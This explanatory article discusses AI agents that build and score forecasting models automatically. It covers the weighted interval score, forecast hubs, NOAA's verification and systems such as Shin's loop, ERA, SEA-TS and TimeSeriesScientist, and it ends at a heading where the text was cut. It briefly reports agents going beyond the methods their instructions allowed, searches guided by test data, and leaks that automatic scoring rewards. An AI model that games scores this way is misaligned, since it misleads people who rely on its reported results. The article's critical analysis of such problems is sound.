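# Can AI agents reliably build and test forecasting models when scoring is automatic?

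## How forecasting models are scored, and what can be automated

A forecasting model is a program that uses currently available data to predict later values. Weather services, public health agencies and electricity companies run such models daily or weekly, and can later compare the predictions with what happened. Meteorologists call this comparison forecast verification, and a computer can do most of it. An AI agent (a language model that plans, writes and runs code, and acts on the results over many steps) can therefore revise and rescore a forecasting model hundreds of times with little supervision. How far anyone should trust the resulting models depends first on what the score measures, on which data, and against which rival forecast.

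### Inputs, outputs and baselines

A model of influenza hospital admissions takes in the weekly counts of past admissions for each US state, perhaps along with other signals such as virus levels in wastewater, and predicts admissions for each of the next four weeks. The prediction may be a single number, but epidemic forecasters usually also want to know how uncertain it is, since a hospital manager plans differently for "about 100 patients, almost certainly under 130" than for "about 100, possibly 400". Many models therefore return a set of quantiles. According to the model, the outcome has a 90% probability of being at or below the 0.9 quantile. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles together bound an 80% prediction interval. A weather model returns far more numbers, covering temperature, wind and humidity at every point of a grid and at several heights.

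A score for any of these predictions means little without a comparison. An error of 40 admissions would be poor in Wyoming in a quiet week and very good in Texas at the peak of an epidemic. Forecasters therefore also score a baseline, a deliberately naive forecast of the same quantities. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has supported since the 2013–14 season, uses a baseline with no epidemiology in it. Its median for each of the next four weeks is last week's count, and its intervals come from past week-to-week changes in the same state. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that 6 of 23 models outperformed the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. Those totals include the baseline itself and an ensemble that the organisers computed from the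 median of the teams' forecasts. Without these two, 5 of 21 models beat the baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second.

### Two common scores

For forecasts that consist of single numbers, the usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), a study of epidemic forecasting, gives the formula for $M$ forecasts with medians $m_i$ and observed values $y_i$:

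$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(m_i - y_i)^2}$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) has the same units as the data, and lower is better. Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight, so two forecasts that miss by 10 and by 50 have an average miss of 30 but an RMSE of about 36. RMSE does not account for stated uncertainty, so a model that gave a range of 80 to 130 gets the same RMSE as one that gave no range if their medians agree.

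Epidemic forecasters mostly use the weighted interval score (WIS) instead, which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, calls the de facto standard of the field. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from a score for one interval. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper ends of an interval that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.2$ for an 80% interval. The interval score is

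$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The forecast thus incurs a cost equal to the width of its interval, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The penalty grows with the distance, and it is steeper for intervals that claimed more certainty of containing the outcome. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

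$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

In an invented example, a model forecasts a median of 100 admissions with one 80% interval, from 80 to 130. If 110 patients arrive, the median is off by 10, and half of that is 5. The outcome lies inside the interval, so the interval score is the width, 50, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.1 gives another 5. The sum of 10 divided by 1.5 gives a WIS of 6.7. If 150 patients arrive instead, half the median's error is 25. The outcome is 20 above the interval, so the interval score is the width of 50 plus ten times 20, or 250, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives another 25. The sum of 50 divided by 1.5 gives a WIS of 33.3.

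Other intervals around the same median would have given these results:

| 80% interval | WIS if 110 arrive | WIS if 150 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 7.3 | 47.3 |
| 80 to 130 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| 40 to 200 | 14.0 | 27.3 |

The very wide interval keeps the score down when 150 patients arrive, but it doubles the score in the ordinary case. The narrow interval scores worst at 150 and has no advantage at 110. Over many weeks, intervals whose width matches the actual uncertainty of the outcome get the lowest average score.

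Statisticians call a score proper if it gives forecasters no incentive to report anything other than what they believe. Bracher and colleagues note that the WIS is proper for any set of nonnegative weights. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, is easy to explain to health officials but is not proper. A forecaster could reach perfect 90% coverage by making nine intervals out of ten infinitely wide and the tenth infinitely narrow. An automatic search needs a proper score more than a human forecaster does, because concern for professional reputation can deter a person from submitting such intervals but cannot deter a program.

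With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a complete predicted probability distribution and the observed value. With no intervals, it reduces to the absolute error of the median. The epidemic forecasting projects described below typically use 11 intervals plus the median, for a total of 23 quantiles. The WIS can be split into the width of the intervals and the penalties for forecasting too high or too low, so a developer can see why a model scored badly.

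### Past data and future outcomes

Testing a forecasting model requires choosing which forecasts to score. The standard design for data ordered in time is rolling-origin evaluation. Suppose a record of weekly admissions runs from 2016 to 2025. The evaluator, the program that runs a candidate model on fixed data and returns its score, gives the model only the data up to the first week of 2019, collects its forecasts for the next four weeks and scores them against the record. It then moves the starting date, or origin, forward by a week and repeats this until the record ends. The average over several hundred origins covers both quiet and bad seasons. A random split of the weeks into training and test data, which is common elsewhere in machine learning, would not be a fair test because the model would learn from weeks that came after the ones it has to predict.

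Tests on past data can use information that forecasters didn't have at the time, even when the code is written to avoid this. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a session from a course on outbreak forecasting, has students combine several models' COVID-19 forecasts and give more weight to the models with better past scores. The code weights each week's forecasts by scores up to the week before, because nobody could have known the current week's score in time. The instructors still describe this as a kind of cheating, because they computed the past scores from the data available at the end of the season, which can include later corrections.

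When an agent tries many models, the organisers need to divide the record further, into a search sample and a holdout. The evaluator scores candidates on the search sample while the agent is still searching. The organisers keep the holdout from the agent and use it to score the chosen model after the search. They need a holdout because the best of several hundred candidates probably owes part of its score to luck on the search sample. In the example, the origins from 2019 to 2023 could form the search sample, and those from 2024 and 2025 the holdout. Putting the holdout last makes the final test resemble the actual job, which is to forecast beyond the period that the model's developer has already studied.

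Both parts of that record cover past periods. A retrospective test uses a past period whose outcomes people already know when they run the test. In a prospective test, forecasters submit their predictions before the outcomes exist. The scoring can happen later. The FluSight organisers computed their results after each season had ended, but the test was prospective because the teams had submitted their forecasts week by week during the season. A prospective test of thirty weekly forecasts takes thirty weeks. A retrospective test can cover ten years in an afternoon of computing, which is why an agent can try many models against one.

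### The scoring workflow

Two public systems show how much of this work is already automated. One is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Each week, modelling teams send the hub a file in a common seven-column format, which lists each predicted number with its forecast date, quantity, place, target week or day, and quantile. By May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models. It stores no model code, so teams can use any method. Software checks each file on arrival and rejects it if the format is wrong or if the team submitted it more than two days after the forecast date. The time limit is meant to keep forecasts prospective, and a public time stamp lets outsiders verify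 this. The organisers made exceptions for teams that had to repair a bug and for new teams with public proof of when they had made their forecasts. Hubs for Europe, for Germany and Poland, and for US influenza have since adapted the design. The US COVID-19 hub paused in the summer of 2024 and restarted late that year under the CDC's own forecasting centre.

The other system belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which publishes comparisons of its physics-based weather models with models that learned from data. The physics-based models are the Global Forecast System (GFS), which CBS News describes as a set of equations that represent the physical atmosphere, and the High Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), used here for short forecasts over the contiguous United States. One AI model, AIGFS, is built on Google DeepMind's GraphCast; according to Shi (2026), NOAA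 launched it in December 2025 to complement the GFS. The other, nested-EAGLE, combines a coarse global grid with a finer one over the United States. For the 2025 comparison, NOAA used ten-day forecasts started four times a day, or 1,460 forecasts per system. NOAA labels these forecasts retrospective, so they show how the AI models would have performed in a year that had already passed.

The workflow starts by fetching the observations. The COVID-19 hub runs a weekly script that downloads reported cases, deaths and hospital admissions from their sources and converts them to the hub's format. NOAA draws on an archive of conventional weather observations and keeps the files that its nested-EAGLE software needs for verification in public cloud storage.

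Next, a program has to match each forecast to the observation it was about, and small errors at this step can make all the later results wrong. A weather model predicts values on a grid, but weather stations are rarely exactly on a grid point, so NOAA's software estimates the forecast at the station by interpolating between the surrounding grid values. In epidemic forecasting, the difficulty is mostly in matching dates. A "one week ahead" forecast of deaths submitted to the hub between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 referred to the difference between the cumulative totals on Saturday 10 October and Saturday 17 October. The FluSight organisers had to shift their hospital data by one day because hospitals reported the previous day's admissions. A program that omitted the shift would have run without an error message and scored every forecast against slightly wrong weeks.

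Computing the scores is trivial by comparison. In NFIDD's exercise, a single function call scores the 2024–25 season of the COVID-19 hub, about two million rows of forecasts from 19 models.

The comparison with a baseline takes more thought. NOAA expresses it as a percentage:

$$100 \times \frac{RMSE_{GFS} - RMSE_{EAGLE}}{RMSE_{GFS}}$$

If the GFS had an RMSE of 2.0 degrees for some temperature and nested-EAGLE had 1.8, the improvement would be 10%. This comparison works because every system forecast the same weather at the same times. Epidemic teams skip weeks, leave out states and join mid-season, which makes their average scores hard to compare. In NFIDD's table for 2024–25, one model has an average WIS of 7.6 and another has 1,315. The first covered 47 of 53 locations for 11 weeks, at only two of the four horizons. The second forecast a single location, evidently the national total, where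 the counts and therefore the errors are much larger. To account for such differences, hub evaluators compute a relative WIS. For each pair of models, they take the ratio of the average scores on the forecasts that both models made, then combine these ratios into one number per model. The two models have relative scores of 0.77 and 1.04, so the gap between their averages came mostly from what they had chosen to forecast. NFIDD cautions that the method works reasonably well only if any two models share at least about half of their targets. It also cannot correct for teams skipping the hardest weeks.

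In the last step, NOAA publishes scorecards with one cell for each variable, height and forecast day. Cells are blue where the AI model had the lower RMSE and red where it had the higher. NOAA also publishes a running version for nested-EAGLE with a 12-day delay, and no program could score a ten-day forecast much sooner. NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* describes verification as the last stage of a pipeline that starts new forecasts four times a day. NOAA plans to let outside researchers test their own AI models with the metrics it uses for the GFS and the HRRR.

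A scorecard shows which model did better but not why. AIGFS did better than nested-EAGLE over 2025, and NOAA takes this as evidence that nested-EAGLE needs a longer training period, since it was trained on 8 years of data and AIGFS on 45. NOAA may well be right, but the models also differ in design and training dataset, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of training length.

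Scores can also be used to produce forecasts. One of the COVID-19 hub's combined forecasts is a weighted median of the predictions from the ten models with the best WIS over the previous 12 weeks. An agent that revises a model after each score relies on scores more heavily, because it uses them to change the model itself.

### What people fix beforehand

Each step of the workflow repeats one operation on new data, so a program can do it. But someone has to choose the target, data, baseline and scoring method before the first run, and these choices can change which model ranks first.

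The target defines which quantity to forecast and how far ahead. In 2021–22, FluSight changed its target from the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness to laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions, partly because COVID-19 had changed who went to a doctor and why. In September 2021, the organisers of the COVID-19 hub shortened their main ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks ahead to one, after the longer forecasts had proved unreliable.

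Choices about data affect the results. For 2021–22, the FluSight organisers began scoring with the forecasts of 21 February 2022, so that hospitals would have had two weeks to adjust to mandatory reporting. They scored against the data as they stood on 12 September, left out teams that had submitted less than 75% of the forecasts, and kept national totals out of the main results because such large numbers would have outweighed those of the states. Each of these choices is defensible, but another competent group could have made each one differently.

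A weak baseline makes any model look skilful. *EpiFlow* measures its models against ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past values and errors, whereas the hubs use a flat line at last week's count. In NFIDD's data, the models that submitted regularly in 2024–25 included a seasonal average, which predicts from the same time of year in earlier years. All nine forecasts that were not baselines had a better relative WIS than the seasonal average, but only six beat the flat line. The seasonal average was a weak baseline because COVID-19 does not yet follow the seasons closely.

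The scale used for scoring can change how models rank. When NFIDD's instructors took logarithms of all the counts before computing the WIS, which gives proportional errors more weight and large absolute errors less, CMU-TimeSeries went from worse than the flat baseline to third place overall. The same change did not alter the team rankings in FluSight's 2021–22 season, so its effect is hard to predict.

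Bracher and colleagues give an example in which two proper scores disagree. Two forecasts of hospital demand have averages of 60 and 80, and the second is narrower. The actual demand is 190. The first forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. The second does better on the WIS, where lower is better, because its quantiles were closer to 190. It scores 88.9 against 105.3 for the first, according to a correction by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022). A planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Bracher and colleagues think the second was arguably more useful in such a case, but they say the choice of score depends on how different errors affect the people who rely on the forecasts.

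## How an agent builds a forecasting model against an automatic score

With an evaluator in place, an agent needs only a script to change and a rule for choosing which version to change next. The simplest agent loop keeps whatever improves the score. A person supplies a first version of the script and a budget of attempts, and the evaluator scores that version. The loop then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

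1. The agent reads the log of earlier attempts and changes the script.
2. The evaluator runs the changed script on the search sample and returns a score, unless the script crashes.
3. The agent adds the attempt to the log, with its score and a one-line description.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous best version.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) sets out this procedure for economists. Shin, who works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted the loop from autoresearch, open-source code that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. Economists have always tried alternative models, but usually by choosing among options fixed in advance, such as which variables to put in a regression. An agent that edits code can replace the whole method.

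### The four files

Shin's test problem was to combine 23 individual predictions of euro area GDP growth, taken from a quarterly survey of professional forecasters, into one. A simple average is hard to beat here because weights estimated from a short record contain large errors. In 2019 Shin and Francis Diebold had proposed peLASSO, a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. They chose its two settings in hindsight. The agent's task was to find a rule for choosing them using only the data available at the time of each forecast.

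The whole arrangement fits into four files:

| File | Contents in Shin's application | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | About 835 words on the goal, the rules, the benchmarks and the logging | The researcher, before the search |
| Script | Code that turns 23 forecasts into one; at first, their simple average | The agent |
| Evaluator | Code that runs the script for each past quarter and computes the RMSE | Nobody during the search |
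| Log | One row per attempt | The agent adds rows |

The evaluator computes the RMSE by rolling-origin evaluation over 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016. One log begins with the simple average, which scored 1.504. The agent first tried choosing a peLASSO setting by cross-validation, leaving out parts of the past data and checking the forecasts for them. That lowered the RMSE to 1.469, and the agent kept the change. The next attempt crashed and the one after scored 1.956, so the agent went back to the version that scored 1.469 and tried something else.

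Shin ran three such searches with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Opus 4.6 model. Each search had a budget of roughly 200 attempts, with at most 30 minutes per attempt. Across the three searches, the agents made 661 attempts, of which they kept 149 and discarded 504, while 8 crashed. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so a small outer program started a new session whenever the old one was full. The new session used the log and the saved versions of the script to pick up where the old one had stopped. The instructions therefore tell the agent to log each score before deciding whether to keep the change, so that the record is complete even if a session breaks off between the two steps.

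Code can enforce some of the researcher's rules. The evaluator controls which data reach the script, and a simple check can detect whether the agent has altered any other file. But the researcher also told the agent not to combine peLASSO with other methods. No program can easily check that, and any script that returns a forecast gets a score, whatever method it uses. The instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas, and all three searches eventually went beyond tuning peLASSO. Shin's remedy is the log, which at least lets a reader see when each search did so.

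Another weakness of keep-or-discard, which better instructions would not fix, is that it builds on only one script at a time. If an agent replaces a well-tuned statistical model with a new kind of model that is slightly worse at first but would be better after ten rounds of adjustment, the loop discards the new model after one round. Shin notes that an evolutionary or tree search could replace the simple loop.

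### Tree search in ERA

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which keeps every candidate program in a tree. The starting program is the root, and the language model makes each new program from an existing one, which becomes its parent. The search can return to any program in the tree.

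Each round begins by selecting a program to rewrite. From the tree $T$, the search takes the program $u$ with the highest value of

$$\text{RankScore}_T(u) + c_{puct}\,P_T(u)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{total}}}{1+V(u)}$$

The first term favours programs whose scores rank well among all the programs so far. Using ranks lets the same formula work for scores on different scales, such as a WIS of 30 and an error of 0.7. The second term favours programs on which the search has built little. $V(u)$ is a visit count that starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the search adds a program anywhere below $u$. $N_{total}$ is the sum of all visit counts, and $P_T(u)$ is 1 divided by the number of programs in the tree. The constant $c_{puct}$ sets how much weight exploration gets, and a value of 1 worked well in the researchers' tuning.

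In an invented example, the starting program A has led to a better program B. The language model has then rewritten B three times, and each result was worse than B but better than A. If ranks run evenly from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, B has a value of 1.14 and the best of the three failed rewrites has 1.10, so the search picks B for another rewrite. If the fourth rewrite is also worse than B, B drops to 1.11 and the best failed rewrite rises to 1.12. The search then builds on that failed rewrite, which a keep-or-discard search would have thrown away.

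The language model then receives the selected program and its score, along with a description of the task, the metric and the relevant data, and writes a new version. In the COVID-19 task, the researchers start the prompt with a function that predicts the average of the training data in every case. They ask for a better function and a list of settings to try, and tell the model not to cross-validate because their own code does that. ERA runs the new program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, scores it, and adds it to the tree. It then raises the visit counts of all the programs above it. When the budget runs out, ERA returns the program with the best score.

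The formula is a variant of the one in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games. Unlike the legal moves in a chess position, the possible rewrites of a forecasting program can't all be listed, so ERA never treats a program as fully explored.

### What the tree adds

Aygün and colleagues compared tree search with a cruder method, which is to ask a language model for many independent programs and keep the best. One of the tasks was influenza forecasting, scored by WIS. ERA built 128 programs per search, against 1,000 independent attempts, and each figure is the best of three experiments:

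| Language model | Best independent program | ERA | Reduction in WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.6 | 93.1 | 13% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.7 | 88.0 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 74.6 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 72.7 | 21% |

Repeated experiments typically differed by about one point, and by more with GPT-5, so the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be due to chance. All of these scores were measured on the validation data, and ERA was trying to improve them during the search. They are good evidence that tree search reaches a better score with fewer attempts, but they don't show whether the programs also forecast better on new data.

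The table also doesn't compare tree search with keep-or-discard. The closest comparison is between ERA and AIDE, an earlier coding agent that *SEA-TS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a greedy search. ERA ranked higher than AIDE on average across 16 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. But Aygün and colleagues had developed ERA and tuned its exploration constant on those same competitions, and the two systems differ in more than their selection rule. It is therefore hard to say how much of ERA's advantage comes from the tree search.

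In ERA's searches, the best score tends to improve in jumps and level off after 300 to 1,000 programs. The researchers also ran separate searches for different published methods, each with a summary of the method in the prompt. For COVID-19, these summaries were the short descriptions that forecasting teams had filed with the hub, one of them only three sentences long. ERA could also combine two finished programs. A language model explained how they differed, and a new search started with the instruction to join the best parts of both. On a cell biology task, 24 of 55 combinations did better than both of the programs they came from.

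Much of the expertise in the resulting programs thus comes from people who had already worked on the problem, so agents may do less well in a field with little published work to draw on.

### ERA on general time series

In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, ERA's COVID-19 forecasts had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble. To test the method beyond one disease, Aygün and colleagues also applied it to GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks drawn from 28 datasets. The datasets cover seven domains, with observations at intervals from seconds to years. The benchmark's score, a normalised mean absolute scaled error (MASE), compares a model's errors with those of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. A score of 1 equals that baseline, and lower is better.

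In the first study, ERA ran a separate search of 300 programs for each task and could use standard statistical and machine-learning libraries. It skipped the five largest tasks because they needed too much computation, and the researchers used the naive baseline's scores for those. ERA's overall score was 0.671 (lower is better), compared with 0.679 and 0.680 for the top two models on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025. Most of the winning programs used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, or combined several simpler models.

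ERA leads the best rival by about 1%, and the comparison is uneven. ERA had 300 attempts at every task, while several of the leading rivals were pretrained models built to forecast any series without separate development for each. A company that forecasts one important series might well choose ERA's approach, but one with ten thousand minor series probably couldn't afford it.

The second study was closer to what such a company needs. ERA had to write a single forecasting program for all 97 tasks, using only basic numerical tools and a calendar of public holidays. The resulting program estimates the base level of a series and subtracts it, then does the same for the trend, the seasonal cycle, and the effects of dates and holidays. It then adds these parts together, along with a correction for its most recent errors, to produce the forecast. For each task, the program uses whichever of eight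 preset configurations scores best on the validation data.

This single program scored 0.734, ahead of 26 of the 30 models on the leaderboard, which is a strong result for a program with no pretraining and no neural network. The search had some human help. After an initial search reached 0.82, the researchers allowed more configurations and advised the system to use the holiday calendar, which improved the score to 0.77. A last search of 500 programs improved it to 0.734.

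Both results compare ERA with a frozen leaderboard. GIFT-Eval's organisers corrected the data and the scoring in July 2025, and in August they tightened the criteria for one category after finding that test data had leaked into the training of many pretrained models. Aygün and colleagues cite these changes as their reason for not submitting to the live leaderboard. The leak would have improved the scores of ERA's rivals, so it does not count against ERA, but the developers computed both results themselves on past data.

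ERA also did well on ZAPBench, a benchmark built on a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in a zebrafish larva. The task was to predict the neurons' activity up to 32 time steps ahead. The best program from one search beat all the published baselines at every horizon except one step ahead. The researchers ran a second search for that case, and the resulting program beat the baselines there too. Both programs trained in under two hours on one modest graphics processor, whereas the best earlier model had needed 36 hours on 16 larger ones.

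### SEA-TS: a normalised score and a code review

A program can score well because of a mistake. For example, if it computes a moving average that includes the value it is supposed to predict, its error will be very low in testing, but it will be useless in practice. Keep-or-discard and ERA's selection rule would both build on such a program because they use only the score. Xu and colleagues at the energy company EcoFlow designed SEA-TS (Self-Evolving Agent for Time Series Algorithms) with this problem in mind. It also uses a tree search, but it changes the reward and adds an automatic code review.

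Some earlier agents gave a fixed reward of 1 for any improvement, however small. SEA-TS instead computes

$$A_j = \frac{\mu - M_j}{\sigma}$$

where $M_j$ is the new program's error, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors of all programs so far. If past errors average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a program with an error of 29% earns 0.2 and one with 20% earns 2. Every program above the new one in the tree also receives this reward. The search then chooses where to continue by

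$$\frac{Q_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{parent}}{n_j}}$$

Here $Q_j$ is the sum of the rewards earned by program $j$ and its descendants, $n_j$ is its number of visits, and $C$ is about 1.41. This rule uses the average reward of a program's whole branch, whereas ERA's ranks each program by its own score, so here a program that led to several good successors can rank above one with a slightly better score.

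After every run that finishes without an error, a language model checks the code for five kinds of fault: the use of future information, mistakes in converting predictions back to their original units, overlap between training and test data, errors in the prediction code, and saved parameters that do not match the model. If it finds one, the program gets a reward of −1 and cannot become the best solution. Another call to the model adds the finding to the prompt for all later attempts. One such addition is an instruction to shift a series by one step before computing any moving average.

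This is a sensible addition to a tree search, but the penalty is milder than it looks. A sound program whose error is one standard deviation worse than average also gets a reward of −1, so a leaking program still ranks above a sound one that performs worse than that. The algorithm also adds the leaking program's error to the history before the review, so an implausibly low error pulls down the mean and makes later sound programs look worse. Xu and colleagues write that rejecting a valid program is better than letting a flawed one through, yet under the example prompt in their appendix, the reviewer should flag an error only if "100% confident". They do not report in their results section how often the reviewer was right, or how the search performs without it.

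Xu and colleagues tested the system on forecasting solar power and household electricity use, with 500 attempts per task. Each search started from existing code for the task. One dataset is public and covers 137 solar plants in Alabama, and the others belong to EcoFlow. The baselines, TimeMixer and Timer, are published neural networks for time series.

| Task | Baseline | Measure | Baseline error | SEA-TS error | Relative reduction |
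|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, public data | TimeMixer | Mean absolute error | 2.929 | 1.757 | 40% |
| Solar, EcoFlow data | TimeMixer | Total error as a share of total output | 25.75% | 17.12% | 34% |
| Household use, EcoFlow data | Timer | Total error as a share of total use | 47.47% | 39.74% | 16% |
| Household use, EcoFlow data | TimeMixer | Average percentage error | 29.34% | 26.17% | 11% |

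(The paper's abstract gives the second and third gains as 8.6% and 7.7%, which are differences in percentage points.)

Some of the code that produced these results is inventive. One of the solar programs has a component for the afternoon decline in sunlight that is penalised during training if its output rises between 15:00 and 18:00. Xu and colleagues say that neither the starting code nor the prompts suggested this. Another program sets its forecasts to zero at night. Rules like these suit solar panels but would be wrong for most other series, so part of the lead over TimeMixer may come from specialising a general-purpose design.

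A more serious problem with the gains is that the search may have used the test data. Xu and colleagues divide the data into training, validation and test parts, but in the algorithm they describe, the error on the test part guides the search. If their code follows that description, each result is the best of up to 500 attempts on the same data used for the final comparison, and nobody has checked the winning programs on data the search had not used. They also report that the agent found it useful to filter out anomalous users, but they do not say whether it did so only in the training data. If it also removed those households from the test data, the forecasting task became easier.

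### TimeSeriesScientist: four agents and a fixed set of models

ERA and SEA-TS focus almost entirely on the forecasting program. In *TimeSeriesScientist*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the work in practical forecasting is cleaning data, checking results and combining models. Their system divides this work among four agents, which all use OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

The first agent, Curator, finds missing values and outliers and decides how to treat them. It then plots the series and describes its trend and seasonal pattern. Planner uses this description to pick candidates from a fixed library of forecasting models. It tries a limited number of settings for each, then ranks the models by their average percentage error on validation data. Forecaster decides whether to use the best model alone or combine several, and must fix any weights before it gets the test data.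 Reporter writes up the forecast with confidence intervals and the reasons for each decision. For example, for a series of electricity consumption with strong cycles and no lasting trend, the system chose three standard methods (ARIMA, Prophet and exponential smoothing) and gave more weight to those that captured the seasonal pattern.

This design uses the score to choose models and settings from a list, and no agent rewrites a model's code in response. The system therefore cannot create a new component like the afternoon component in SEA-TS, but it also has fewer ways to introduce a hidden fault into a program.

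Zhao and colleagues evaluated TimeSeriesScientist on eight public benchmarks, covering areas such as electricity, weather, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. Its mean absolute error was on average 38.2% lower than that of the best of five general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. This result is less informative than the comparison with statistical methods, because such language models are weak baselines for numerical forecasting. Against statistical methods, the average reduction was 10.4%, and for short horizons simple linear models sometimes matched the system or slightly beat it. The comparison did not include trained neural networks like the ones SEA-TS started from. On electricity consumption, the better system depended on the error measure. TimeSeriesScientist had the lower absolute error, but Claude 3.7 had the lower percentage error, at 32.2% against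 40.2%.

Zhao and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time. The average error rose by 41.8% without data preparation and by 28.3% without the analysis of trend and seasonality. Leaving out the search for good settings made the results 36.2% worse. The full system was best in only six of the eight cases tested, so the effects varied. Still, the averages suggest that an agent that can only change the model may miss similarly large improvements from working on the data.

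### Costs, and the data behind the gains

None of these developers gives a total in dollars, but some report enough to show how much computing a search takes. For COVID-19, Aygün and colleagues used 2,000 programs per search. An average program took 1.2 minutes on an ordinary processor and needed about 9,600 tokens (word fragments) of input and 3,400 of output. A full search therefore took about 40 hours of running time, 19 million input tokens and 7 million output tokens. On GIFT-Eval the average program ran for 53 minutes, so running 300 of them one after another would take 11 days. Google can run many at once, however. In the cell biology task, 500 programs at 8 minutes each finished in about seven hours, which implies that nine or ten were running at any time.

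SEA-TS makes up to four calls to a language model per attempt, or at most 2,000 per task. Making all four calls in each of 500 attempts would use 25 to 65 million input tokens, based on the ranges that Xu and colleagues report. They list the price of these calls as a limitation, but most of the time goes into training the candidate models, each of which takes minutes to several hours. With several models training in parallel, a task usually finishes within a week. The number of attempts an agent can make therefore depends heavily on how long the forecasting model takes to train.

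In every case, the developers of the system measured its gains themselves, on periods that had already passed. The results still differ in how well they separate the search from the final test:

| System | Attempts | Data that guided the search | Data behind the reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin's loop | 661 in three searches | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025, added after the search |
| ERA on GIFT-Eval | 300 per task, or over 1,000 for the single program | Validation data | Separate test data |
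| SEA-TS | 500 per task | Test data, as the algorithm is written | The same test data |
| TimeSeriesScientist | A limited number of settings per model | Validation data | Separate test data |

Shin separated the search data from the later data most strictly, keeping the later data out of the agent's working folder throughout the search. All three of Shin's searches produced models that beat the simple average on the quarters used in the search, and two of the three models still beat it on the later quarters.

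## When tests on past data contain information from the future

A test on past data is fair only if all the information the forecasting model receives was available on the date of each forecast. Any other information is leakage. It can come from code that uses later values, figures that an agency corrected after the forecast date, or a language model whose training data included the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term feature leakage for inputs unavailable at the time of the forecast and parametric leakage for outcomes in the pretraining data. Revised figures are a form of feature leakage, but they need separate treatment because they can enter a test even when its code is correct.

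### How a leak lowers the error

Suppose a developer rescales ten years of weekly hospital admissions by dividing every count by the highest one, which is 1,000 and dates from January 2022. A program that forecasts from November 2021 receives the latest count, 200, as 0.2. No earlier week has reached 1, so the highest peak must still be ahead, and a program built for values between 0 and 1 is also given the height of that peak. Filling gaps with later values also leaks information from the future. If the count for week 10 is missing and the code copies in week 11's count of 180, a program that repeats the last count will forecast week 11 perfectly.

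Revised data can leak information from the future even when the code uses nothing dated after the forecast. In another invented case, many hospitals report late over Christmas, so on the day of the forecast a state's count of admissions for the week is 60. Once the late reports arrive, it is 100. The following week, 105 patients are admitted. A program that uses the last count as its forecast would have missed by 45 at the time. If a developer runs the same program a year later on the corrected record, it misses by 5.

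A language model's memory leaks future information through the code the model chooses to write. An agent asked to forecast GDP growth from 2015 to 2022 may have been trained on hundreds of accounts of the 2020 lockdowns. It could write a rule that sharply cuts the forecast for the second quarter of 2020, which a person reading the script would notice. It could also choose a method that copes well with one huge fall and a fast recovery, which would look like ordinary good judgement.

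All of these leaks make the error smaller, so the evaluator scores them as improvements. The code runs without crashing, and the search builds on the leak. Most people would be suspicious of an error of almost zero, but not of a 5 or 10% gain, which is about what a developer hopes to find. The automatic code review in SEA-TS, the energy forecasting agent, might catch the rescaling or the backward filling, but it would miss revised data because that leak doesn't show up in the code.

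### Revisions in economic data

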